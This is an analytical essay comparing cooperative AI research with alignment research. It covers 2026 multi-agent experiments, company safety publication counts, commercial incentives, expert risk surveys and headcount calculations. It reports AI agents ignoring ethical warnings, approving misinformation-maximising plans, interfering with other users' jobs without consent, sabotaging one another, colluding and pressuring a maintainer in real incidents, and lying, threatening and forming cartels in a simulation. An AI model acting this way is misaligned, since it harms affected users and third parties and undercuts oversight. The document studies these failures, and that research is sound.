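Several experiments from 2026 test whether good behaviour in one model carries over to a group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. All the agents in a team shared one goal, so these tests cover failures within one owner's team.

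Every task put a business goal in tension with an ethical one. Ten of them asked an AI consultancy for a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, and were based on conduct that a US regulator had alleged to be unlawful. In the other two, a team of coders built either a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

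With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7, based on the principles Anthropic trains its models to follow. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing more requests, since a refusal got a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system wrote them also gave the single agents higher ethics scores, 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

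The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to think about ethics at all. Some agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a plan that maximised misinformation and sent it to another agent for approval. That agent approved the plan, even though it had built a more balanced system itself.

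A better-aligned model narrowed the ethics gap in some tasks. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 cut the gap from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy, on a 0-to-1 scale, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but the gap stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. This is only slightly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

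*Aligning AI Teams* went back to the sepsis and news tasks with one manager and eight coders. In the sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. They couldn't do both. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so a system had to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least:

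(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the ordinary team was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for the older Opus 4.1. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So the improvement that Shen and colleagues saw with Opus 4.5 didn't continue steadily in later models. This may be partly because the two studies organised their teams differently.

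Much of the trouble in the sepsis task came from agents leaving safety to one another. Across the five models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more cases than the ordinary team. The difference fell to about 4 points after controlling for whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less in the news task. In the sepsis task, teams with both a safety lead and a shared safety document did about 32 points better than ordinary teams, and so slightly better than single agents.

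A developer therefore can't test one model and assume that a team of its copies will behave the same way. But these experiments are much less informative about cooperative AI in the narrow sense, because the agents had no conflicting interests to bargain over.

### Experiments with agents for different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied situations closer to the farmers'. They tested 77 scenarios in which several users, each with their own goal, drew on the same limited resource. In one arrangement, each user had a separate agent and the agents could talk to each other. In another, one coordinator served all the users.

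The scenarios had four settings. Researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs, software developers competed to get their code into a release, and patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the fourth, personal assistants arranged group meals, reservations and trips. The table shows how much of the best possible result each arrangement achieved in the first two settings, and how often it succeeded in the clinic.

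| Setting | Opus 5: one coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the clinic, success meant booking the urgent patient in time and finding a new appointment for the patient who had to move. With personal assistants, it meant that the group's order or booking met one user's request. The coordinator managed this about twice as often as the separate agents.

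In the shared-budget setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the group score didn't count the other users' annoyance. A high group score is therefore an imperfect measure of cooperation that people would accept.

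The personal assistants often acted before they had read their messages. In at least 94% of the completed runs, the user's request had reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67%. More than half the runs with Claude models also contained claims about people that the agents had no evidence for. Claude Opus 5, one of the tested models, judged whether claims were unsupported, and nobody checked its judgements against human ratings.

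Simple changes helped a lot. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's. For the personal assistants, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when repeated with a check that blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when repeated without it. In the shared-budget setting, a team lead told to put the most valuable work first did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight users.

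Ordinary engineering may not solve the problem. Paliskara and colleagues found that different settings needed different fixes. In a shared workspace that develops without a plan, nobody may have the authority to appoint a lead or set the rules. Two rival companies, for example, might each insist on choosing the lead.

The study also doesn't show that perfectly loyal agents fail. An agent that makes things up or never acts fails its own user, so better single-agent training might close part of the gap. Another part may come from loyalty itself, since an agent that runs its user's unimportant job serves that user well but uses up a budget that others need more. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and separating them would be a useful next step for cooperative AI research.

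Interests clashed more directly in an Anthropic experiment that gave agents in a shared codebase slightly different goals, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The agents often escalated to sabotaging each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that such encounters will soon be more common outside the laboratory, and that the volume of interactions between agents could plausibly exceed that between people.

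### Would alignment have prevented the recent incidents?

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also pointed to real incidents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the foundation, Anderson describes three as cases where the involvement of multiple agents was important. In the first, a developer's agents secretly coordinated during an attack on another company. In the second, agents in a security test pressured a volunteer software maintainer, and some coordinated across test runs that were supposed to be separate. In the third, a hacking group divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to many agents.

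Better alignment of each agent would probably have prevented most of the harm in the first two incidents. Anderson acknowledges that the agents in the first incident were unlikely to find each other unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The developer had also switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse. Interaction between the agents still seems to have made matters worse, because they shared methods and took their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Testing the agents one at a time could have revealed their willingness to cheat, but not how far it would spread.

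In the hacking campaign, by contrast, each agent could do its own small task faithfully without seeing the harm. Making those agents more loyal to their user would have helped the hackers. Stopping such a campaign depends on safeguards that assess the agents' work as a whole, which Anderson says most current monitoring doesn't do well.

In all three incidents, agents or the people directing them combined their efforts too well rather than failing to cooperate, so the incidents support research on multi-agent safety and collusion more than research on helping agents reach good deals. They also show why the two kinds of research should be closely connected. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under other agents' direction contributed to the first incident by making them too ready to defer. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, threaten rivals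 and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic left that training out of a later model, and the behaviour disappeared.

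## Whether cooperation research would be done anyway

A newcomer to a neglected problem adds little if companies would soon have solved it anyway. Companies that sell AI agents have good reason to make their own agents work well together, and by 2026 several were publishing research on groups of agents. They have much less reason to fund research on fair bargaining between rival companies' agents, or on keeping disputes between those agents from escalating. Similarly, companies mainly fund the parts of alignment research that improve their products.

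Suppose AI agents from different companies start signing large contracts with each other in 2030, and nobody today is working on how to prevent the agents from breaking them. If companies would solve this themselves by 2029, a researcher who solves it in 2027 prevents no harm. If companies would start only after a costly failure in 2031 and then need three years, the same researcher prevents up to four years of broken contracts. Today's headcount is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it prioritizes improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support.

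### Why companies might do the work

People already use products in which one person's agent interacts with another's, and Paliskara and colleagues list several. A tool from the delivery company DoorDash lets several people's agents add food to one group order. Slack Code brings agents from different developers into channels that a whole team uses, and OpenAI's "dots" give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. If these agents keep getting group orders wrong, customers will leave, so the companies have a reason to fix the problem even without grant funding.

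This fits Critch's forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning wouldn't be neglected by 2030, because companies would have uses for it. But he expected work on preventing harms that several companies' systems cause together to stay neglected. Courts find it easier to define and punish a harm when one party is responsible, so he thought companies would learn to prevent single-party harms first. He also thought that two agents dealing with each other have less attention to spare for outsiders, because each makes the other's surroundings more complicated.

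If he is right, the number of papers on multi-agent systems could grow quickly while the work that cooperative AI researchers care about most barely grows.

### What three companies had published by mid-2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help people misuse them. They included papers that a company had published on its website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the category that fitted it best.

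| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that would be safer from the start) | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control | 0 |

Human feedback, power-seeking, honesty and model organisms fit the narrow definition of alignment fairly well. These topics have 38 papers between them, or 57 with interpretability, while multi-agent safety has none.

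Because companies don't publish all their research, Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives companies might have to do each kind: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products.

Concerns about reputation and regulation give companies only weak incentives to research multi-agent safety. When several companies' systems interact badly, it may be unclear who caused the harm, whereas a chatbot that threatens a user can be traced to one company. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, interactions between trading algorithms helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market, though no single algorithm was designed to do that. Unclear responsibility also makes it harder to write effective rules. Companies have a stronger incentive to do the research to improve their products, since agents that work in the real world will have to deal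 with other agents.

Delaney and colleagues saw a further obstacle. Rival developers might have to work together to test how their systems interact, but competition law could make that difficult, though it often allows competitors to cooperate on matters such as technical standards. The companies also might not want to discuss trade secrets.

They concluded that multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. Their detailed forecast for multi-agent safety was less pessimistic, because they expected it to become more relevant to companies as agents grew more autonomous. But they thought that some barriers, such as uncertainty over who is to blame, might remain.

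### How much the count missed

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the zero understates what the companies were doing. Google DeepMind had already published Melting Pot, the set of multi-agent tests described earlier, and had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent". The search missed this work because some papers had a first author from elsewhere, some weren't linked on the company's website, and some had titles without the right keywords. Senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sat on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board, which shows some interest at the top of these companies but doesn't commit them to any research.

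The data also had gaps on other subjects. After Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the IAPS study on LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented that the data missed about half of the company's interpretability work. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had neither a matching title nor a link on the company's website. He decided not to add them by hand because that would have treated the companies inconsistently. Correcting an earlier, bigger error added 19 papers, none of them mainly about multi-agent safety. IAPS's web summary, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still gives the total from before that correction, 61 papers.

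If the search had missed half of all papers at random, a zero would still be informative. With five multi-agent safety papers in existence, the chance of missing all five would be:

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

But the search was especially likely to miss cooperation research, because its keywords came from the vocabulary of AI safety, which people who study cooperation often don't use. The count is therefore good evidence that the companies published little under the name of multi-agent safety, but weaker evidence about how much useful work they did.

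### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind has since published work plainly on the subject. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, describes linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It calls these markets a "sandbox economy" and uses "permeability" to mean how much the sandbox and human economies can affect each other. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to supervise in real time, so Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards in place beforehand. They also consider using auctions to divide resources fairly, a topic that belongs to cooperative AI even on the narrow definition.

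*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, argues that the first AI system with human-level general abilities may be a "patchwork" of many agents with different skills and tools, none of them generally intelligent, that together can do what no single one could. These agents could form automated firms or deal with each other through markets. If that happens, multi-agent safety will be part of the main safety problem for any company trying to build general AI, and it will be hard for these companies to leave the work to someone else.

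Anthropic published two studies in 2026. In the August experiments, agents with clashing goals sabotaged each other, and the November study tested agents working for different users. Both appeared on Anthropic's own websites, so they would have met one of the conditions in the 2024 count. Paliskara and colleagues also released three of their four test environments for others to use, though they still called these settings "understudied".

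In the August study, Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a clear request and getting back a result, but have trouble when they must treat each other as lasting equals with their own goals and nobody in charge. This difference shows where commercial effort had already gone. Customers with large coding jobs need agents that can use other agents as tools, so companies have had a strong reason to make that work.

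By July 2026, groups of agents also had a place in international guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which sets out ten principles. The sixth is "multi-agent stability", meaning that a system should withstand failures that arise from interactions between agents. The report calls it one of the most recently developed principles in the area and describes what several companies had done about it:

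- Anthropic limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can pass tasks on to one another.
- Microsoft tested a large network of agents and found risks such as false information that grows as agents repeat it, and "worms" that spread from agent to agent.
- Google DeepMind described how agents might overwhelm a shared resource, or set off a chain reaction by responding to each other's moves.
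- Tencent keeps each agent in a separate compartment, so that a failure in one can't spread to others on the same machine.

These measures mostly limit damage. They would help if a faulty agent started sending bad instructions to a hundred others, but would do little for two agents that work properly but can't agree on a price. A company can also adopt most of them without consulting its rivals.

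Regulation has changed more than Delaney and colleagues expected. The companion report describes government bodies in the United States, China and Singapore that now treat interactions between agents as a distinct risk. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by the Australian government, analyses agents that work across organisational boundaries. If such guidance becomes law, companies will have to do some of this research to comply.

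Unclear blame has been harder to resolve. According to the companion report, methods for assigning responsibility when agents fail and for pricing the risk for insurance are still at an early stage. Until they improve, a company that invests in preventing a shared failure can't expect lower premiums or smaller damages.

Rival developers may find it easier to work together. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks by mid-September. They could use that relationship to test their agents against one another, though they may not.

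The 2024 forecast was too pessimistic about whether companies would take up the subject. It was more accurate about the kind of work they would do, since much of the practical effort concerns a single company's own agents. The multi-agent share of all safety research may not have risen much. At the three main machine learning conferences, that share was at most 2.6% in 2025 and 2026, and company work on other safety topics was also growing.

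### What no single company is paid to provide

A company that makes its own agents better at teamwork keeps most of the benefit, because customers will pay more for the better product. But a company that develops a method to help agents from rival companies trust each other has to share the benefit with everyone who uses it.

Suppose ten companies each have a tenth of the market for agents. One of them could spend $30 million on a method that lets agents from any company make promises others can rely on. The method is worth $100 million to users as a whole, and each company can earn back what its own users gain. The developer would earn $10 million and lose $20 million. If it spent the same $30 million on teamwork among its own agents, and its customers valued that at $40 million, it would make $10 million. A company that looks only at its profits develops the shared method when:

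market share × total value > cost

Suppose a method from cooperative AI research would cost $30 million to develop and bring $100 million in benefits to users, and each company would gain in proportion to its market share. A company would profit from funding the method alone only if its market share were above 30%. One dominant company might pay for it, but ten equal ones wouldn't. The ten could split the cost at $3 million each and all come out ahead, but each would do better still by letting the other nine pay, which is the kind of cooperation problem the field studies.

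Companies do sometimes solve cooperation problems. The companion report lists several shared protocols that agents use to call tools, exchange messages and make payments, and predicts that deployments across company boundaries will depend on them. Every company gains when its agents can reach more shops and services, just as every phone company gains when its customers can call other networks. But these protocols don't ensure that the offers agents exchange are fair.

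Companies may even earn money by making bargaining worse. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a used car and the seller would accept as little as $10,000, so a deal creates $2,000 of gain. Two moderate agents split this evenly and always agree. A tougher agent wins $1,400 of the gain for its user, but one negotiation in five breaks down. Its user can expect:

0.8 × $1,400 = $1,120

A tough agent has a higher expected gain for its customer than the $1,000 from a moderate agent, so customers will pay for it. The other side's expected gain falls from $1,000 to 0.8 × $600 = $480. Together, the two people have an expected loss of $400, and if the other side buys a tough agent too, negotiations may break down even more often. More spending on negotiating agents would then look like progress in cooperative AI while making the joint outcome worse.

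Some companies would want to prevent failed negotiations. A marketplace that takes a commission on every sale loses money when negotiations fail, so it has a reason to offer agents that settle, or to write rules that reward settling. These measures work only within its own marketplace. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. He points to markets, where different institutions hold different powers, as a better arrangement, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach someone able to put it right.

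The joint funding call of June 2026 is based on a similar view. Google DeepMind, one of the funders, writes that "no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone". The call's priorities include stress tests of the protocols agents use to establish who they are, build a reputation and make commitments. Google DeepMind is helping to pay outsiders for this research, so it clearly thinks the work matters and apparently doesn't expect to do all of it in-house.

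### The same test for alignment

If work that companies would do anyway counts for less in cooperative AI, it should count for less in alignment too. Delaney and colleagues thought reinforcement learning from human feedback benefited companies most by making their systems much more helpful. The technique also made offensive answers rarer, which protects a company's reputation and helps it obey laws on hate speech. A philanthropist who funded ordinary work of this kind today would mostly be saving AI companies money.

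Companies have less to gain from other parts of alignment. Methods such as debate may need years of research before they help a product, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer techniques with quicker returns. Making a system less inclined to seek power could make it less useful for jobs that need long-term planning. Research on model organisms carries legal risk, because a company that has shown how its models could become deceptive may find it harder to deny negligence if one later does harm. Companies have good reason to run safety evaluations, but they also face a temptation to design tests that their models will pass.

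The table gives a rough sorting of problems in both fields, based partly on the incentives that Delaney and colleagues describe.

| Field | Problem | Commercial reason to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI, wide definition | Getting one company's agents to work as a team | Strong |
| Cooperative AI, wide definition | Letting different companies' agents exchange messages and payments | Fairly strong, through shared standards |
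| Cooperative AI, narrow definition | Fair bargaining and credible commitments between rivals' agents | Weak |
| Alignment | Getting a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers | Strong |
| Alignment | Understanding how a model works inside | Moderate, and mostly indirect |
| Alignment | Supervising work that people can't easily check | Weak in 2024, probably growing as models take on harder jobs |
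| Alignment | Training models to misbehave in order to study them | Weak |

The multi-agent work that companies have most reason to do falls mostly outside the narrow definition of cooperative AI. The wide field could therefore grow quickly on company money while the narrow one stays small. A student who hears that companies are now hiring for multi-agent work should ask whose agents they would be working on.

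Companies seem to pay for a larger share of alignment research than of cooperative AI research. Of the 80 papers in the 2024 study, 69 were on human feedback, interpretability, robustness or safety evaluations, and Delaney and colleagues mostly saw no reason for companies to lose interest in these. The other seven categories shared 11 papers. Multi-agent safety and control had none, and model organisms had one. Leaving out commercially attractive work would therefore remove far more people from alignment than from narrow cooperative AI, and the headcount ratio would shrink. A funder should compare work on bargaining between rivals' agents with work on alignment's own unprofitable problems, not with the work of the hundreds of people who train chatbots to be helpful.

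Commercial incentives are also weaker for the worst outcomes in both fields. If an AI disaster did $1 trillion of damage and bankrupted a company worth $100 billion, the company's owners would lose only a tenth of the total. They would still try hard to avoid it, but less hard than society would want. If several companies caused a disaster together, each company's expected loss could be even smaller, because each could hope to shift the blame to the others.

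### When skills for cooperation do harm

A critic of cooperative AI can object that some of this research shouldn't be done by anyone, because cooperative skills are dual-use, meaning they can be used for harm as well as good. An agent that understands what another agent wants can offer it a better deal, but can also deceive or manipulate it. Cooperative skills can also help agents carry out the threats and collusion described earlier. Delaney and colleagues cite apparent collusion between fairly simple algorithms that set fuel prices, so collusion doesn't require advanced AI.

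The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts the objection and responds with a policy it calls "differential progress". It wants to support research that advances skills that make people better off in many situations, relative to skills that also help agents deceive or disempower others. Under this policy, a project can have harmful uses as long as its cooperative benefits clearly exceed the help it gives to such agents.

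Suppose one project produces a general method for predicting what another agent will do. It adds 10 units of benefit through better deals and 9 units of harm through better deception. Another project produces a digital escrow service, which holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, and adds 6 units of benefit and 1 of harm. The prediction method does more for cooperation, but its net benefit is 1 unit, compared with 5 for the escrow service. Escrow has the higher net benefit because it supports one kind of promise and is almost no help in making threats. Courts similarly enforce sales contracts but refuse to enforce blackmail.

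In practice nobody has such numbers, and the researcher doesn't control who uses the results. A tool that lets an agent bind itself to any rule could support fair contracts for years before someone uses it for extortion. The policy is also harder to apply to more basic research, because a theorem about commitment may have uses that nobody foresees. It works best for applied projects, such as tests that detect collusion.

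Alignment has a dual-use problem too, since methods for making a model obey its user also help users with bad aims. Critch recommended human-robot interaction research but raised a similar concern about it, because he had seen work in the area aimed at deceiving people.

Companies may well develop some dual-use skills anyway, such as reading an opponent's intentions in a negotiation, because customers will pay for them. If companies would have produced a result at about the same time, a paper on it does little extra harm, which someone might use to defend the project, but it also does little extra good. A researcher worried about misuse therefore gives up little by leaving such skills to companies and working on escrow, collusion tests or other safeguards that fewer customers will pay for.

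## Whether both fields are small for what is at stake

Alignment research has about 600 people to cooperative AI's 25, but it could still be too small for its problem. Similarly, a town of 100,000 people with 40 doctors and 2 dentists has 20 doctors for every dentist, but it needs more of both.

A field is too small if the harm one more researcher would prevent outweighs the cost of employing them. That depends on how much harm the problem could do, what share of it research could prevent, and how quickly the benefit of adding researchers declines. Nobody knows these inputs precisely. Plausible guesses put the right size for alignment anywhere between one person and 12,000, and the range for cooperative AI is about as wide.

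### Safety's share of AI research

In 2019, the three leading machine learning conferences accepted 2,701 papers, of which 9 (0.3%) were about safety. The share rose to 1% in 2022 and 4.2% in 2024. In 2026, with NeurIPS still to come, it had reached only 8.3% (999 of 11,979 papers). Multi-agent safety accounts for a much smaller share, one in every 1,240 papers accepted since 2019.

The companies that build the largest models devote a small share of their staff to safety. Arb Research compared five of them in 2025 and found that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at the company with the largest share and less than 1% at the one with the smallest. Leaders' stated fears don't explain the difference. Leaders at the company with the largest share put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and those at the company with the smallest put it at 20%. At the other three, where safety teams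 made up less than 3% or 2% of staff, leaders' estimates ranged from about zero to above 5%.

Olson wrote in her March 2026 column that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" compared with the money for making systems more powerful. According to the website Mentat, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies with more than 11,000 employees combined, or 3.4%. About 200 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Her counting method is undisclosed, and her figure for OpenAI is 13 times McAleese's, so they evidently define safety work differently.

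These figures also give an upper limit on the number of people building AI capabilities at the four companies. About 10,600 employees work on something other than safety, or 28 for each member of the safety staff. Not all of them are capabilities researchers, since they include lawyers, salespeople and accountants. But the figure excludes capabilities researchers at other companies and at universities.

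It isn't clear whether safety research is catching up with capabilities research. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for technical safety. At 35%, the ratio of capabilities to safety would double in a little over six years. Yet safety's share of conference papers doubled between 2024 and 2026. Both could be true, since most of the new safety papers come from people outside the organisations McAleese counted.

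The share of people working on a problem is a better measure of priorities than of whether the work is enough. A company of 50,000 people with 1% of its staff on safety has 500 safety researchers, while a company of 4,000 with 5% has 200. If the problem needs 300 researchers, only the company with the lower share has enough.

### How experts rated the two risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 experts, compares the stakes most directly. It uses the 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, two of which roughly match the two fields. MIT's web summary of the survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines the risk closest to alignment as AI that acts against human goals, especially those of its designers or users. The risk closest to cooperative AI, "multi-agent risks", covers conflict, collusion, chains of failures and a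 lack of trust among AI systems.

The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and saw each other's ratings and reasons before revising their own. Each rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

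| | AI pursuing its own goals | Multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who claimed relevant expertise | 125 | 109 |
| Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, if companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts | 9% | 5–10% |

(The range for multi-agent risks follows from two of the survey's results. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and only five others stayed above 10%.)

On these figures the two risks are about equally serious, and the survey isn't precise enough to show a small difference between them. For another risk, dangerous capabilities, 120 experts gave an average of 21.5% without extra efforts, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. Averages from groups of 125 and 109 probably have margins of error of a few points too. The experts disagreed most about the chance of the very worst outcomes, and misalignment was among the risks they disagreed about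 most. Some thought AI systems had no real goals of their own, while others thought a disaster was unlikely but would unfold very fast if it came.

Neither category fits its field exactly. Multi-agent risks include security holes and chains of failures, which are outside the narrow definition of cooperative AI. For example, a market crash set off by trading agents might count as a catastrophe on financial grounds alone, even if none of the agents was bargaining. Races between companies or countries to release unsafe AI are failures to cooperate, but the survey puts them in a separate category, with a 7% chance of catastrophe after practical efforts. Part of another category, dangerous capabilities (12%), could also count toward alignment, since misaligned systems are one way such capabilities could do harm.

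The probabilities may be much too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than most AI experts, and those who study a particular risk may worry about it most. In long-range forecasting, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher odds than generalists with good forecasting records have. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites tournament forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. But those forecasts defined catastrophe more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths instead of one million, which could explain much of the gap.

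If the experts are roughly right, though, the risk is far above what other industries accept. MIT notes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The experts' average estimate for misalignment was about 17% without extra efforts. This is a strong argument for acting on the risk, but that could mean regulation or slower deployment, so the ratings alone can't show that either field needs more researchers.

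### What one more researcher might prevent

A worked example shows what else one would have to assume:

harm prevented = chance of catastrophe × size of loss × share of the risk that one more researcher removes

Suppose that in each field 10% more researchers would remove 0.1% of the risk. The 0.1% is a guess, and probably the weakest number in the example. Adding one researcher to a field of 600 would then remove 1/60,000 of the risk, and adding one to a field of 25 would remove 1/2,500. Suppose also that a researcher costs $150,000 a year, or $750,000 for the five years the survey covers.

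The high estimates of risk come from the survey and are 9% for misalignment and 7.5% for multi-agent risks, the middle of its range. The cautious estimates are 0.1% and 0.01%, respectively. Both cautious estimates lie within the range of the tournament forecasts, but the split between the fields is invented. For the size of the loss, the example uses $100 billion, where the survey's top level begins, and $10 trillion, well inside that level.

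The last column gives the number of researchers at which the next one would prevent exactly $750,000 of harm. It assumes logarithmic returns.

| Field | Chance | Loss | Harm one more researcher prevents | Break-even size of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.1% | $100 billion | $1,700 | 1 |
| Cooperative AI | 0.01% | $100 billion | $4,000 | Less than 1 |
| Alignment | 9% | $100 billion | $150,000 | 120 |
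| Cooperative AI | 7.5% | $100 billion | $3 million | 100 |
| Alignment | 9% | $10 trillion | $15 million | 12,000 |
| Cooperative AI | 7.5% | $10 trillion | $300 million | 10,000 |

With the cautious probability estimates and the smaller loss, neither field is worth its cost. With the experts' estimates and the larger loss, alignment should be 20 times its present size and cooperative AI 400 times. In the middle pair of rows, alignment has five times as many people as it should, and cooperative AI has a quarter of the people it should.

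In all three pairs, one more researcher does 2.4 to 20 times as much good in cooperative AI as in alignment. So cooperative AI could be the better choice of the two even if it doesn't need more researchers.

The size of the loss and the chance of catastrophe matter more here than the headcounts. Using the larger loss instead of the smaller one multiplies every result by 100, and replacing the cautious estimate of the chance with the experts' estimate multiplies the result by 90 for alignment and by 750 for cooperative AI. Valuing a million deaths at $10 million each gives $10 trillion, which would favour the larger loss. The survey treats a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as the same level of harm, though its researchers acknowledge that such thresholds might not be equivalent.

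The share of the risk that research could remove is just as uncertain. The experts thought practical efforts would cut the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by nearly half, from about 17% to 9%. If doubling the field could achieve all of that, the share would be more than 60 times the one assumed here, and alignment's break-even size in the middle case would be about 8,000 instead of 120. But the efforts they imagined presumably included laws and company policies as well as research. The share could also be smaller than assumed, or even negative if research mostly helps companies release powerful systems sooner, as Critch feared.

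A field can be far too small and still have little hope of solving its problem. On the assumed curve, expanding alignment from 600 people to 12,000 would remove only about 3% of the risk:

1% × ln(12,000/600) ≈ 3%

Each of those researchers would be worth paying for, because 3% of an expected loss of $900 billion is $27 billion. But 97% of the risk would remain. Someone who wanted to remove most of it would have to look for better methods or slow AI development, however many researchers there were.

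The example stops at 2030, but much research takes longer to produce useful results. It also counts only losses to people alive now. Someone who gives great weight to human extinction because it would prevent all future generations from existing would use a far larger loss in the calculation, and almost any field working on it would then look too small. They would learn little from the break-even sizes and would want to know how many people could usefully work on the problem.

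### Comparisons with other large projects

Other large technical efforts give a rough idea of how many people such work can use. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed several, including the Human Genome Project with about 3,000 researchers, and concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The commenter got the numbers from ChatGPT, so they need checking.

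The figure of 3,000 for the genome project's workforce looks about right. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, lists 20 universities and research centres in six countries. yourgenome's *The Human Genome Project* gives the same number of institutions and describes the workforce as "thousands of scientists", which supports a figure in the thousands but not 3,000 exactly.

Three thousand people would be five times the number in technical safety and 120 times the number in narrow cooperative AI. The gap in total effort may be larger. If all 3,000 had worked full time from 1990 to 2003, they would have put in 39,000 researcher-years, compared with roughly 3,100 so far in alignment. The 39,000 figure is a maximum, since they surely didn't all work full time throughout.

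The comparison looks quite different in terms of funding. NHGRI gives the Human Genome Project's initial projected cost as $3 billion, or about $230 million a year over 13 years. Prices have more than doubled since 1990, so that would be around $500 million a year today. That is close to what funders gave AI safety as a whole in 2025 and less than a third of what they may give in 2026, but far more than cooperative AI's budget.

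The genome project was also easier to staff, because everyone knew what a finished sequence would look like, progress was easy to measure, and the centres could divide the work among themselves. The project read more than 92% of the genome, as much as the technology allowed, and that part was useful without the rest, which yourgenome says was completed in 2022. Alignment researchers don't agree on what a solution would look like, and a method that keeps 92% of powerful AI systems safe could still allow a disaster.

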